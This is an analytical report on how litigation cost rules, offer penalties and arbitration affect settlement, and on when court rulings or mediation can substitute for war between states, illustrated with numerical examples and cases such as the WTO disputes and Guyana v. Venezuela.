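Florida applied the English rule to medical malpractice claims from 1980 to 1985. The state's medical association supported the law, then supported its repeal after several expensive and well-publicised verdicts for plaintiffs.

Two studies of the Florida experiment conflict on the basic facts. In 1990 Edward Snyder and James Hughes compared insurers' records of claims under the two rules. Helland and Yoon's *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes* (2014) used records of lawsuits that closed between 1976 and 1989, and included only cases in which the injury and the filing fell under the same rule.

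| | English rule | American rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claims dropped, Snyder and Hughes | 53.9% | 43.5% |
| Remaining claims settled, Snyder and Hughes | 87.6% | 81.1% |
| Claims dropped, Helland and Yoon | 32.9% | 35.6% |
| Remaining claims settled, Helland and Yoon | 74.2% | 79.4% |

Snyder and Hughes concluded that the English rule made trial more likely for a given claim, as the forecasting view predicts. But it also led plaintiffs to drop the kinds of claim most likely to reach trial, so trials became rarer overall. Their figures imply that about 6% of all claims went to trial under the English rule, compared with 11% under the American rule.

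In Helland and Yoon's data, courts decided about 17% of cases under the English rule and 13% under the American rule. Helland and Yoon counted summary judgments as failures to settle and left out claims that never became lawsuits. But when they used Snyder and Hughes's dates and added the unfiled claims, the settlement rate was still lower under the English rule (73%) than under the American rule (83%). They suggest that Snyder and Hughes's American-rule figures may be inaccurate because the data include claims from the mid-1970s, when trials were more common. Helland and Yoon's evidence on settlement seems stronger, though it only compares rates.

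The findings are more consistent on the strength of the cases. *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules* (Hughes and Snyder, 1995) found that plaintiffs won more often, received larger awards and settled for more under the English rule. They won 21.6% of trials, compared with 11.4% under the American rule. The average judgment, counting defeats as zero, was $69,390, compared with $25,190. Hughes and Snyder infer that the claims remaining when the parties chose between settlement and trial were stronger under the English rule.

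Helland and Yoon tested whether selection alone could explain the larger sums. Even under the least favourable assumption about which cases the rule had moved from settlement to trial, they found that the median award rose from about $225,000 to at least $335,000 in 2011 dollars. Average settlements rose too. But they also assumed that the English rule never leads parties to settle a case they would otherwise have taken to trial, which leaves out the effects of risk aversion and higher spending.

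The Florida evidence therefore gives some support to the prediction that fewer of the surviving claims settle under the English rule. It can't show whether the cause is conflicting forecasts or private information, because both explanations imply the same result. The law also exempted insolvent parties from paying the winner's costs, so it put less pressure on some plaintiffs than a pure English rule would.

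### Evidence from England and the laboratory

England and Wales saw the opposite change in 2010, when one of the two courts that hear intellectual property cases there capped the costs a winner could recover at £50,000. The other, the High Court, kept the old rule. *The Effect of Fee Shifting on Litigation* (Helmers, Lefouili and colleagues, 2021) compared the two courts using more than 2,000 case files from 2007 to 2013.

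After the cap, plaintiffs filed more patent cases. Smaller plaintiffs settled more often and won less often, and larger plaintiffs spent less. Helmers and colleagues had used a version of Bebchuk's screening model to predict this pattern if a cap increased filings. In the version of that model used throughout this report, moving from the English to the American rule also lowers the trial rate and the plaintiffs' win rate. The results support the private information view only modestly, because the settlement effect appeared only among smaller plaintiffs and the cap may also have attracted weaker cases.

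In a 1988 laboratory experiment, Don Coursey and Linda Stanley found the reverse. They had pairs of students at the University of Wyoming bargain over tokens worth money. If a pair failed to agree, a random draw divided the tokens and the pair paid a fine of 40% of the tokens' value. Pairs settled more often when whoever did worse in the draw paid the whole fine than when they split it. Katz reads the result as evidence of risk aversion, which real litigants may also have. But both sides knew the odds of the draw, so the experiment left out private information and differing forecasts, the two things that could make the English rule discourage settlement.

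### Penalties for refusing an offer

The English rule penalises a party for losing, while an offer-of-settlement rule penalises a party for refusing an offer and then doing no better at trial. The best-known offer-of-settlement rule is Rule 68 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which dates from 1937. Under this rule, if a defendant formally offers $1,000 and the plaintiff refuses and wins only $800, the plaintiff keeps the $800 but pays the costs incurred after the offer.

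Yoon and Baker (2006), in *Offer-of-Judgment Rules and Civil Litigation*, report that practitioners and judges have long considered Rule 68 largely inconsequential. The costs it covers are usually small, such as docket and printing fees, and exclude lawyers' fees. The rule also does little when the court will award all or nothing. If the only possible awards are 100 and 0, whether the plaintiff does better than an offer between them depends only on who wins. The offer then has the same effect as making the loser pay these costs, which American courts already do.

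Only defendants can make offers under Rule 68, and the rule can shift settlement terms in their favour. Suppose the loser pays both sides' costs, which total 20, the defendant is certain to lose, and damages are equally likely to be 20 or 60. Without an offer rule, the plaintiff would receive 40 on average at trial and the defendant would pay 60. If the defendant first offers 20 under the rule and the plaintiff refuses, the plaintiff has to pay the costs whenever damages turn out to be 20. The plaintiff would then receive 30 on average and the defendant would pay 50, so the bargaining range moves from 40–60 to 30–50.

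Lucian Bebchuk and Howard Chang argued in 1999 that offer rules can bring settlements closer to the expected judgment when the two sides have unequal costs. Suppose both sides know that the court would award 40, and that a trial would cost the plaintiff 6 and the defendant 14. Under the American rule, a defendant who makes the final offer can settle for 34, and a plaintiff who makes the final demand can get 54. Now suppose either side can make a formal offer. If the other side refuses it and does better at trial, the side that made the offer pays both sides' costs. Otherwise, the side that refused pays them. A plaintiff offered 34 would refuse, win 40 and make the defendant pay all the costs, so the defendant has to offer 40. For the same reason, the plaintiff can't demand more than 40. The settlement no longer depends on who makes the final offer or whose trial costs are lower.

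The English rule can also reduce the effect of unequal costs, because only the two sides' combined costs matter to each of them. But it shifts settlements in favour of the side with the stronger case, even when costs are equal. Gong and McAfee find the same effect in *Pretrial Negotiation, Litigation, and Procedural Rules*, where the two sides choose how much to spend at trial. They define a fair settlement as the claim multiplied by the chance that a piece of evidence favours the plaintiff.

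Whether offer rules produce more settlements depends on what the parties disagree about. In 1994 Kathryn Spier studied a model in which a defendant makes an offer to a plaintiff with private information. Katz reports that an offer rule led to more settlement than the American rule when that information concerned the size of the award, and less when it concerned the chance of winning.

A variant of the running case shows why. Suppose the defendant is certain to lose, and only the plaintiff knows its damages, which are equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 60. The court's award may miss the true figure by up to 20 either way, and every error in that range is equally likely. Under the American rule, the defendant's best offer is 30, and half the plaintiffs refuse it. If the side that does worse at trial than the refused offer must pay both sides' costs, the best offer rises to 40 and only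 a third refuse. The defendant offers more because the award is less likely to exceed a higher offer. But when the award is all or nothing, the offer rule works exactly like the English rule, and the trial rate rises from 50% to 58%.

New Jersey provides the best evidence from real cases. Since 1971 its rule has let either side offer to settle, but until 1994 a party who refused an offer risked paying at most $750 of the other side's lawyers' fees. The state then removed the cap. Yoon and Baker compared New Jersey suits with those in neighbouring states, using a large insurer's records from 1992 to 1997. After the change, suits took 2.3 months (about 7%) less to resolve, and the insurer's legal fees fell by nearly $1,200 (about 20%) per case. The amounts plaintiffs received didn't change significantly.

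That fits Spier's prediction if the parties to car accident claims mostly disagree about damages. Risk aversion could also explain the result. The study measured delay and fees, which can fall even if the number of trials doesn't. Laboratory results are mixed. Pairs in Coursey and Stanley's experiment settled most often under a version of Rule 68, but Brian Main and Andrew Park found in 2002 that offer rules had no significant effect on whether people settled.

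### Final-offer arbitration

An arbitrator can reward moderate proposals directly through final-offer arbitration, in which each side submits a proposal and the arbitrator must choose one of them. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator may choose any award. Major League Baseball has used final-offer arbitration for salary disputes since the 1970s, and the United States has used it for some medical bills since 2022.

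Suppose the arbitrator's preferred award is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 60, and the arbitrator picks whichever proposal is closer to it. If the defendant proposes 20 and the plaintiff proposes 60, each proposal has a 50% chance of being chosen and the average award is 40. If the plaintiff asks for 80 instead, its chance falls to 25% and the average award to 35. Each side does best here by proposing the end of the range that favours it, so the procedure deters proposals beyond the plausible range but doesn't bring the two sides to the middle.

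Earlier experiments found that more pairs failed to settle under final-offer arbitration than under conventional arbitration. In most of those experiments, neither side had private information, and the pairs bargained before they submitted proposals. Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening changed both features in *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (2024). In each of 1,530 negotiations among 204 students, one student knew whether the facts favoured a high or a low award, and the other made a single offer. Arbitration cost each of them 75 cents.

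| | Predicted to reach arbitration | Reached arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional arbitration | 33% | 41% |
| Final proposals submitted after bargaining | 33% | 56% |
| Final proposals submitted before bargaining | 25% | 37% |

Whether proposals came before or after bargaining made a large difference, while the gap between 41% and 37% could easily be chance. When proposals came after bargaining, the uninformed person risked submitting the wrong one to the arbitrator. This made arbitration more valuable to opponents with weak cases, who should have refused any offer below 180 cents, whereas under conventional arbitration they should have accepted 100. Many people offered less than 180, perhaps because the right offer was hard to work out. Early proposals gave the uninformed person some evidence about the opponent's case while there was still time to settle.

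Private information explains only part of these results. Under all three procedures, people with weak cases refused about a quarter of the offers that should have been good enough for them. Some may have thought the offers unfair, and better rules about who pays after a refusal wouldn't necessarily overcome that objection.

### Setting the price of refusal

A tribunal's designer has to decide who receives the penalty as well as how large it is. When the two sides agree on the odds, fee-shifting only moves money between them, and a trial still costs them 20 in total. The insurer that gains a reputation worth 25 by fighting would therefore refuse to settle under the English rule too, because it would pay at most 48 − 25 = 23 and the plaintiff would want at least 28. If the tribunal kept the American rule and charged each side a fee of 3 for a trial, they could settle for 27 to 28.

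A fee also wastes less than a rule that deters trials by encouraging both sides to spend more on lawyers. Katz points out that a tax on litigation only transfers money to the public, while extra legal work uses up resources. Tai-Yeong Chung suggested in 1996 that a plaintiff who refuses an offer and then does no better should pay the defendant's later costs to a third party. The defendant would then have less reason to make an offer just to collect the penalty.

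If going to trial costs too much, parties with good cases will pay to avoid a fair hearing. In the screening example, a fee of 10 a side would end all trials, because the plaintiff would do best by demanding 40 and every defendant would pay. But a defendant with a 20% chance of losing would then pay twice the expected judgment. Without the fee, that defendant would have gone to trial and spent 30 on average. A low trial rate is therefore poor evidence that a penalty works well unless settlements also resemble what the tribunal would have awarded.

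A margin for error can protect people who refuse an offer for good reasons. Under Florida's current offer rule, a defendant who refuses a plaintiff's offer owes extra only if the judgment is at least 25% higher than the offer, according to JD Supra's *50 State Survey*. A defendant who refused to pay 40 would owe nothing extra after a judgment of 45. Ancient Athens used a different kind of margin, penalising losing parties for frivolous litigation only if they won fewer than a minimum number of the jury's votes. Bebchuk and Chang defended this approach in 1996, arguing that someone who loses badly is more likely to have known the case was weak.

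The form of the penalty should also match the dispute. If the tribunal can award intermediate amounts and the parties mainly disagree about how much is due, a penalty tied to a refused offer gives both sides a reason to make realistic proposals. If one side will win everything, the same penalty becomes a loser-pays rule and may cause more trials. A flat fee for going to trial avoids that problem, but parties who refused an unreasonable offer also have to pay it.

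## When a verdict can replace a war

Fee rules and penalties work because the loser of a lawsuit usually can't reject the judgment and keep fighting. States and other opponents with no stronger authority above them often can. A verdict can replace a war between them only if both sides prefer going to court over fighting beforehand, and the loser still prefers to obey after the verdict.

### A cheaper lottery

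Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.7, the winner would take everything, and each side would suffer losses worth 0.1 from the fighting. War is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to A and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to B.

A court now offers to award all the territory to one side, with the same odds as war. If the hearing is free, going to court is worth 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B. Before the verdict, both prefer court to war because it offers the same gamble without the destruction.

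The court's odds can differ somewhat from the war's. A does better in court than at war if its chance of winning in court is above 0.6, and B does better if A's chance is below 0.8. If the sides set the odds with an agreed simulation of the war, the simulation could be off by almost 10 percentage points in either direction and both would still do better in court. If each side lost 0.04 by going through a hearing, A's chance would have to be between 0.64 and 0.76.

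Powell (2006) makes the general argument in *War as a Commitment Problem*. However complicated a fight may be, if both sides know the odds and fighting destroys something, both would do better with a lottery that has the same odds and destroys nothing. This is true even if they enjoy taking risks or can't divide the prize. Powell therefore rejects Fearon's view that an indivisible prize is a separate explanation of war. The two sides could draw lots, as in the painting example, so the obstacle is that they can't bind themselves to the result.

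Powell compares this to a contract dispute. Both parties gain from arbitration if it is cheaper than going to court and leaves their chances of winning roughly unchanged, but they gain little if the loser can ignore the ruling.

### Why the loser might still fight

If the court rules for B, A has nothing but can still get 0.6 on average by going to war. B can get 0.2 the same way if the court rules for A. The ruling doesn't change either side's army, so it doesn't change the odds of winning a war. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* makes the same point about the loser when two countries draw lots for a holy site.

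The winner can foresee this. If the ruling favoured B, B could keep the peace by offering A between 0.6 and 0.8 of the territory. If it favoured A, A could offer B between 0.2 and 0.4, keeping 0.6 to 0.8 for itself. Either ruling would return them to the bargaining range they started with.

A ruling holds only if the penalty for defying it is at least as large as what the loser could gain by fighting, which is 0.6 for A but only 0.2 for B. An enforcer might therefore be able to deter B but not A. B would then refuse to go to court, because it would lose everything there 70% of the time, and the other 30% of the time A would ignore the ruling and fight, leaving B with 0.2. Going to court would give B 0.06 on average, compared with 0.2 from an immediate war.

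The court could instead take away the loser's means to fight. Both sides might hand their weapons to a custodian before the ruling, for example. But each would have to trust the custodian and believe that the other had handed over everything.

In Powell's basic model, a war settles the dispute because it eliminates the loser. Leventoğlu and Slantchev object that such final outcomes are very rare, and that the theory doesn't explain how a more limited war could solve a commitment problem. The objection also weakens the contrast between wars and verdicts, since the loser of an ordinary war, like the loser of a verdict, may be able to fight again.

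### Divisions that need no enforcer

Suppose the court divides the territory instead, giving A 0.7 and B 0.3. Neither side can gain by fighting, since A would get only 0.6 and B only 0.2. The same is true of any division that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8, and it remains true as long as the odds of winning and the losses from fighting stay the same.

The lottery and the 70–30 division are worth the same on average before the lottery is drawn, but once the result is known, only the division leaves both sides with more than they could get by fighting.

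Many small lotteries can have nearly the same result as dividing the territory. If the territory consists of ten equal plots and the court draws lots for each one, giving A a 0.7 chance each time, A ends up with six, seven or eight plots about 70% of the time. With a hundred plots, A's share falls between 0.6 and 0.8 about 98% of the time. A court that can only pick winners may therefore do better with many small disputes than with one large one, provided the parties wait for all the rulings before deciding whether to obey.

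### Merit and power

Most people expect a court to decide who is right, which may have nothing to do with who would win a war. Suppose fighting over a territory worth 1 would leave state A with 0.6 and state B with 0.2. If the law gives each state half the territory, A will defy the ruling unless the penalty for defiance is at least 0.1. If the law gives everything to B, the penalty has to be at least 0.6. If the law gives A 0.9, B would rather fight, because obeying would leave it with only 0.1. Without a penalty, both states will obey a ruling on merit only if it happens to give A between 0.6 and 0.8.

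A court without an enforcer therefore has to give A at least 0.6, even if A's only claim to the territory is its army. *Conflict and the Social Contract* (Bester and Wärneryd, 2006) cites the economist James Buchanan's version of this constraint, which is that a social contract must respect the "natural distribution" of power by giving each person at least what they could secure without the contract.

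That explains which agreements people will accept, but it doesn't make those agreements fair. B may still be wise to take 0.3 rather than fight for an average of 0.2, especially if the war would kill people who have no say in the decision. The settlement does more moral harm if the court presents it as a finding that A was entitled to 0.7, because that makes a concession to force look like justice. A court could reduce that harm by calling its award a compromise and recording separately who had the better claim.

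Within the range of verdicts that both sides prefer to war, a court can also consider merit, for example by giving A 0.6 instead of 0.8 when B has the better claim. The range is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so a more destructive war gives the court more room to reflect merit. If each side's losses from fighting were 0.3, war would be worth 0.4 to A and nothing to B, and A would obey a ruling that gave it only half.

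Domestic courts can go further and rule on merit because the state is usually stronger than either party. Their rulings still depend on power, though it doesn't have to be the parties' own. Bester and Wärneryd note that even property rights ultimately rest on coercive power.

### When the odds change

A division that both sides accept today may not hold if one of them is growing stronger. Suppose the territory produces income worth 1 each year, and a war now would permanently give A an average of 0.6 a year and B an average of 0.2. Next year, B's chance of winning will rise from 0.3 to 0.6. War will then be worth 0.5 a year to B, so A could keep at most 0.5.

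A can get 0.6 a year by fighting now. If it waits, it gets at most all of this year's income and 0.5 a year after that. A prefers to fight if it values each year's income at more than 80% of the previous year's.

Both would do better if B could credibly promise to take only 0.3 a year permanently. But B would want to break that promise as soon as war was worth 0.5 to it, and A knows this. B's good faith today doesn't help if its future leaders can change their minds.

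Powell shows more generally that bargaining fails in this way when the growing side's war payoff rises by more than peace saves, provided both sides care almost as much about later years as about the present. Here B's yearly war payoff rises by 0.3, from 0.2 to 0.5, while peace saves only 0.2. If B's chance of winning rose to 0.45 instead, its war payoff would rise by only 0.15. A could then keep up to 0.65 a year and would have no reason to attack.

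A court whose verdicts follow the balance of power can't solve this problem, because it would give A 0.7 this year and 0.4 from next year on, and A would rather fight for 0.6. To prevent that fight, the court would have to hold B to the old division after B had become strong enough to overturn it, which again requires an enforcer.

Powell shows that two other causes of war work in much the same way. One is the advantage of striking first. Suppose attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by 15 percentage points. Attacking first would then be worth 0.75 to A and 0.35 to B. These add up to more than 1, so no division would satisfy both. Waiting for a hearing would be dangerous for each side because it would give the other a chance to attack first.

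The other cause is a prize that is a source of power. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the war of 1967. Suppose A's share of the territory would include a mountain pass that raised its chance of winning a later war to 0.95. War would then be worth 0.85 to A, and B could expect to keep no more than 0.15. B would do better to fight now, which is worth 0.2 to it. A court would need to check an award against each side's odds of winning a war after the award is made. Fearon showed in 1996 that if each transfer changes the odds only slightly, A can gain territory step by step without a war.

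Even a stable balance of power can be too expensive to maintain. President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. If A and B each had to spend 0.15 a year on arms to keep a 70–30 division in place, they would be left with 0.55 and 0.15. Each would expect more than that from a war that ended the need for those arms. A verdict doesn't remove this cost if it leaves both sides armed.

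### When strength is private

So far, both sides have known the odds. Bester and Wärneryd ask what any court, mediator or bargaining procedure could achieve if each side privately knows its own strength and can refuse to take part.

Suppose half of all states are strong and half are weak. A strong state beats a weak one 80% of the time, equally strong states each win half the time, and war destroys a fifth of the prize. For a strong state, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original prize against another strong state and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 against a weak one. A strong state that doesn't yet know which type it faces expects 0.52.

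As in the earlier example of a claim for 200, a procedure that always produced a deal couldn't reward claims of strength, so each side's average share would have to be the same whether it was strong or weak. To satisfy a strong state on either side, each share would have to be at least 0.52. Together they would come to at least 1.04, which is more than there is to divide, so some wars are unavoidable even if an enforcer backs every ruling.

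In general, with a share λ of weak states and a probability p that a strong state beats a weak one, peace is always possible only if the fraction of the prize that survives a war is no more than

1 / (1 + λ(2p − 1))

In the example, this limit is about 77%, so peace can be guaranteed only if war destroys at least 23% of the prize. If 80% of states were weak, war would have to destroy at least 32%. Peace is harder to guarantee when most states are weak because a strong state is more confident that its opponent is weak. Better information about the other side's strength makes peace easier to guarantee. If war destroys more than half the prize, an equal split always prevents it.

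### When a mediator is as good as an arbitrator

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) compares an arbitrator who can enforce rulings with a mediator who can only recommend terms. Both privately ask each side how strong it is, and aim to make war as unlikely as possible.

In the same example, the best arbitrator gives two weak states half each. If only one state is strong, it gets about 0.60. If both claim to be strong, the arbitrator gives them half each 43% of the time and otherwise lets them fight. This risk of war stops weak states from claiming to be strong. The overall chance of war is 14%.

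A mediator can't copy these terms. A strong state that knew its opponent was weak would refuse 0.60, because fighting would be worth 0.64. The mediator therefore recommends 0.64 for the strong state 69% of the time and an equal split the other 31%. The strong state still averages about 0.60.

The strong state accepts the equal split because the mediator also recommends one to some pairs of strong states, so its opponent could be weak or strong. War would be worth 0.64 against a weak opponent and 0.4 against a strong one. Given how often the mediator recommends an equal split in each case, there is a 42% chance that the opponent is weak. War is then worth exactly 0.5 on average, the same as the split, so the strong state gains nothing by refusing.

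The chance of war is again 14%. Hörner and colleagues prove that the mediator does as well as the arbitrator throughout their model. If the two sides exchange claims directly, in the simple form of talks that the researchers study, the chance of war in this example is at least 21%, because confidentiality no longer protects a weak state that admits its weakness.

The mediator must also be able to walk away from two states that both claim to be strong, even though this leads to war. If the mediator always kept looking for a deal, weak states would have less to fear from lying, and mediation might do no better than direct talks. One experienced mediator told Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues that mediators understand the need for a credible threat to quit when the parties keep making excessive demands.

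The result also depends on what the private information is about. Hörner and colleagues note that Fey and Ramsay found no advantage for mediation in a 2010 model where each side privately knew its own cost of fighting. A state's expected gain from war depends on its opponent's strength but not on its opponent's costs, so a mediator gains nothing by keeping those costs secret. If both sides know that A's chance of winning is 0.7, a 70–30 division is better than war for both, whatever their costs.

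Enforcement therefore matters less than the lottery example suggests when the problem is private information and a mediator can offer intermediate terms. But the mediator gets strong states to settle by giving them as much as they would expect from war. It can't enforce a ruling on the merits that gives them less, or hold a state that has grown stronger to an earlier division.

### Incentives to arm

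If stronger states get better terms, states have a reason to arm before any dispute begins. Suppose a court always awards A a share of the territory equal to its chance of winning a war, and A can raise that chance from 0.7 to 0.8 by spending 0.05 on weapons. A gains 0.1 of the territory, twice what it spent. If B then spends 0.05 to bring the odds back to 0.7, the two have wasted a total of 0.1 without changing the award. A court that kept to a fixed 70–30 division would give A no reason to arm, since even at the new odds war would be worth only 0.7 to A after costs, the same as the court's award.

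*Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem in a model where states arm secretly before they negotiate. Suppose arming costs 0.09 and makes a weak state strong, with the other numbers as before. If the two sides make demands without talking first, then in the best outcome half of all states arm, and war breaks out only when both sides have armed, which happens 25% of the time.

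Now suppose that direct talks allow a tenth of the strong pairs to settle. If states armed as often as before, the chance of war would fall to 22.5%. But arming would be safer, so more states would arm until an armed state again faced a 50% chance of war, which would happen once 56% of states were armed. The overall chance of war would then be 28%, higher than without the talks.

| | States that arm | Chance of war |
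|---|---|---|
| No talks | 50% | 25% |
| Direct talks that settle a tenth of strong pairs | 56% | 28% |
| Best mediation | 44% | 17% |

Mediation avoids this problem because it raises what weak states receive without giving strong states more than they would expect from war. Meirowitz and colleagues prove that such a mediator does as well as an institution designed to discourage arming, as long as neither has money to hand out or information of its own. The mediator doesn't have to try to discourage arming, because terms that keep weak states from pretending to be strong also reduce the reward for becoming strong.

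The result for direct talks holds when arming is neither very cheap nor very expensive, and it assumes that states can't see each other's weapons. But states might still fight even if they could. *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) models countries that choose how heavily to arm before they decide whether to fight. In that model, some chance of war always remains if the losses from war are neither very small nor very large.

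### Where the courtroom analogy fails

Economists model lawsuits and wars in much the same way. *Belief Management and Optimal Arbitration* (2019) groups Bebchuk's work on litigation with work on international conflict by Bester and Wärneryd, Fey and Ramsay, and Hörner and colleagues, because in all of it either side can veto a proposed resolution. Bester and Wärneryd apply their model to countries dividing fishing waters and to a buyer and seller who may end up in court. Evidence that the other side can check should help in both settings.

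The analogy is weaker once bargaining has failed. A plaintiff can go to trial without the defendant's consent, because a defendant who ignores a lawsuit loses by default. In the running case, the prospect of that trial sets the settlement range. For states, the alternative to agreement is war. If a court lacks compulsory jurisdiction, either state can refuse to appear, so the prospect of a verdict can't set the terms of a settlement. The court has to offer each state more than that state expects from war.

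A lawsuit also has limited stakes. The defendant in the running case can lose at most 110, and will usually still have a home, an income and the protection of the law. A court can threaten these if the defendant doesn't pay. A state that expects to disappear if it obeys a ruling has little left for an enforcer to take, and may fight even when its chances are poor. A court that limits each ruling to part of what the parties own leaves them a reason to obey it.

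Finally, losing a lawsuit rarely makes a party much less able to resist the next one. Exceptions include a patent holder whose patent a court invalidates and an insurer whose loss sets a precedent. But even a litigant who loses everything can usually rely on the state to stop the winner from seizing more than the judgment allows. A country that gives up a mountain pass may have no such protection, so it has to consider both the court's award and what the winner will demand next.

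## Courts and arbitrators without an enforcer

Some tribunals have decided disputes without police to carry out their rulings. To get losers to obey, they had to rely on other consequences of defiance, such as lost trade, or give rulings that losers could accept.

### Medieval merchant judges

In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, merchants from many parts of Europe met at the Champagne fairs in France. A merchant who sold poor goods there could leave before the buyer noticed, and no judge at the fair could seize his property at home. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) ask in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* why such a merchant would pay a judgment.

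Traders in a large market don't all know how the others have behaved, so they can't reliably refuse to deal with cheats. Milgrom and colleagues show that if traders never meet twice and know nothing of each other's past, they all cheat. In their model, a judge solves this by keeping records. Before each deal, traders pay the judge to check whether the other side has an unpaid judgment, and they refuse to deal with anyone who does. A victim of cheating can pay to bring a complaint. The judge then awards damages, which the cheat is free not to pay. Only traders who checked the record can complain, so each has a selfish reason to pay for a check that also protects everyone else.

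In one of their examples, an honest deal earns each side 1, and cheating an honest partner earns 7. Checking the record costs a third, so each future deal is worth two-thirds. Traders value each deal at 90% of the one before, so all their future deals together are worth 6. A cheat will therefore pay a penalty of up to 6 to keep trading, and a penalty of 6 just cancels the extra 6 from cheating. Half of the payment is lost in the transfer, which leaves the victim 3, just enough to cover the cost of complaining.

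If traders valued each deal at only 80% of the one before, their future deals would be worth about 2.7. A penalty large enough to deter cheating would then exceed what a cheat was willing to pay. Exclusion from trade is also a weak threat against someone who plans to retire, or who can gain more from one fraud than from years of honest business.

The historical evidence is less certain than the model. *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2012) found that public authorities, not private judges, enforced contracts at the fairs. New York's diamond trade, which Lisa Bernstein studied in 1992, is closer to the model. Dealers take their disputes to their own club's arbitrators, and the club publicises the names of members who don't pay, but a dealer can still ask an ordinary court to enforce an award.

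### Trade disputes between states

Governments also have future trade to lose. From 1948 they brought trade disputes under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a treaty that the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced in 1995. In their study of early WTO cases, Guzman and Simmons explain that a government could veto a ruling against itself under GATT, and that the WTO's founders removed this power. The WTO still can't force a government to change its laws. If the loser doesn't comply, the WTO can only authorise the winner to retaliate, usually by raising its own tariffs.

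Busch and Reinhardt (2000) borrowed Mnookin and Kornhauser's title, *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, for a study of these disputes. They found that roughly three-fifths ended before a panel of judges ruled, and that defendants tended to concede most in these early settlements, which is surprising if they could ignore the rulings.

The prospect of a ruling can encourage a defendant to settle even if it would defy the ruling. Suppose an illegal tariff is worth 50 to a government, and a ruling against it would do 20 of damage to its reputation. The government would keep the tariff even if it lost. But if it has a 70% chance of losing, the expected damage is 14, so it will make concessions worth up to 14 to avoid a ruling. Once the panel has ruled, the government no longer has this reason to concede, because concessions can't prevent the damage.

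Early settlements can come at the expense of other countries. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* examines trade after every WTO dispute from 1995 to 2011. The complaining country's trade gained disproportionately compared with other members' when the two sides settled privately, but not when a panel ruled and made the facts public.

Since December 2019 the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals, because the United States blocks new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it. Indonesia did this in 2022 after losing to the European Union over its ban on nickel ore exports. In the tariff example, if such an appeal cut the expected damage of a defeat from 20 to 5, the defendant would concede at most 3.5 to settle.

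On 24 November 2026, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to fill the vacancies on the Appellate Body, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again. It argues that the Appellate Body created obligations members had never accepted, and has listed 56 examples. Some members have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitration, but the agreement binds only the governments that chose to join.

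WTO panel rulings may still help governments bargain. In July 2026 a panel reported on China's complaint about Turkish measures on electric vehicles. China and Turkey have since repeatedly asked the WTO to delay adopting the report while they look for a solution.

### Wars and borders

The best-known early success of arbitration between states is the Alabama case. During the American Civil War, British shipyards built the *Alabama* and other ships that the Confederacy used to raid Union merchant shipping. The United States demanded compensation, and some American politicians wanted Britain to pay for prolonging the war or to give up Canada.

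In 1871 the two governments agreed to a tribunal and to the rules of neutrality it would apply. Its five arbitrators came from the United States, Britain, Italy, Switzerland and Brazil. In 1872 they excluded the claims for prolonging the war and awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold. Britain paid the following year.

Britain had good reason to obey, because the award was far smaller than the likely cost of a war over Canada. It also stood to gain from the rule it had broken, since in a future war it would want neutral countries not to build raiders for its enemies. And because the dispute was about money, paying barely weakened Britain's ability to defend itself later.

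Territorial disputes are harder. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, can hear a case only if both states have consented, though the consent may come from an old treaty. The winner can ask the UN Security Council to enforce a judgment, but any of the five permanent members can veto enforcement. The United States did so in 1986, after the court ruled against it for supporting rebels in Nicaragua.

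Studies by Constanze Schulte and Colter Paulson in 2004 and Aloysius Llamzon in 2007 found that states have mostly carried out the final judgments of the International Court of Justice, though sometimes late or incompletely. Libya withdrew from the Aouzou Strip within four months of the court awarding it to Chad in 1994. Chad had driven Libyan forces out of most of its north in 1987, so complying may not have been much worse for Libya than further fighting.

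The balance of power does less to explain why Nigeria, which is far stronger than Cameroon, gave up the Bakassi peninsula after losing it in court in 2002. The handover took until 2008 and followed an agreement brokered by the UN secretary-general and witnessed by the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Their involvement probably made the ruling harder to defy.

A ruling can also make a concession less politically damaging for a government at home, because its leaders can blame the judges. Todd Allee and Paul Huth found in 2006 that leaders were more likely to take a territorial dispute to court when they faced strong domestic opposition to compromise.

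Mediation may still succeed after a ruling fails. In 1978 Argentina rejected a ruling that gave Chile three islands in the Beagle Channel, and came close to invading. The Vatican then mediated, and under a 1984 treaty Chile kept the islands while Argentina gained control of more of the surrounding sea.

### Guyana v. Venezuela

In a current case over its claim to Essequibo, Venezuela has rejected the ruling in advance. Essequibo makes up about two-thirds of Guyana and has large oil deposits off its coast. In 1899 an arbitral tribunal gave most of the area to Britain, which then ruled Guyana. According to Guyana, Venezuela respected this award for more than six decades and declared it void only in 1962, shortly before Guyana's independence (Guyana's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *127th Anniversary of the Arbitral Award of 3 October 1899*). If so, a researcher measuring compliance in 1950 would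 have counted the award as a success.

Guyana took the case to the ICJ in 2018. Venezuela rejects the court's authority but argued its claim there in May 2026, according to World Oil's *Offshore oil dispute drives Venezuela-Guyana case at International Court* (2026). Hearings ended on 11 May, and Jamaica Observer's *Guyana reaffirms confidence in International Court of Justice* (2026) reported that a ruling was likely early in 2027. As of 21 November, the court had not ruled or announced a date for its ruling, according to *Venezuela Again Rejects Guyana Border Court* (Silva, 2026).

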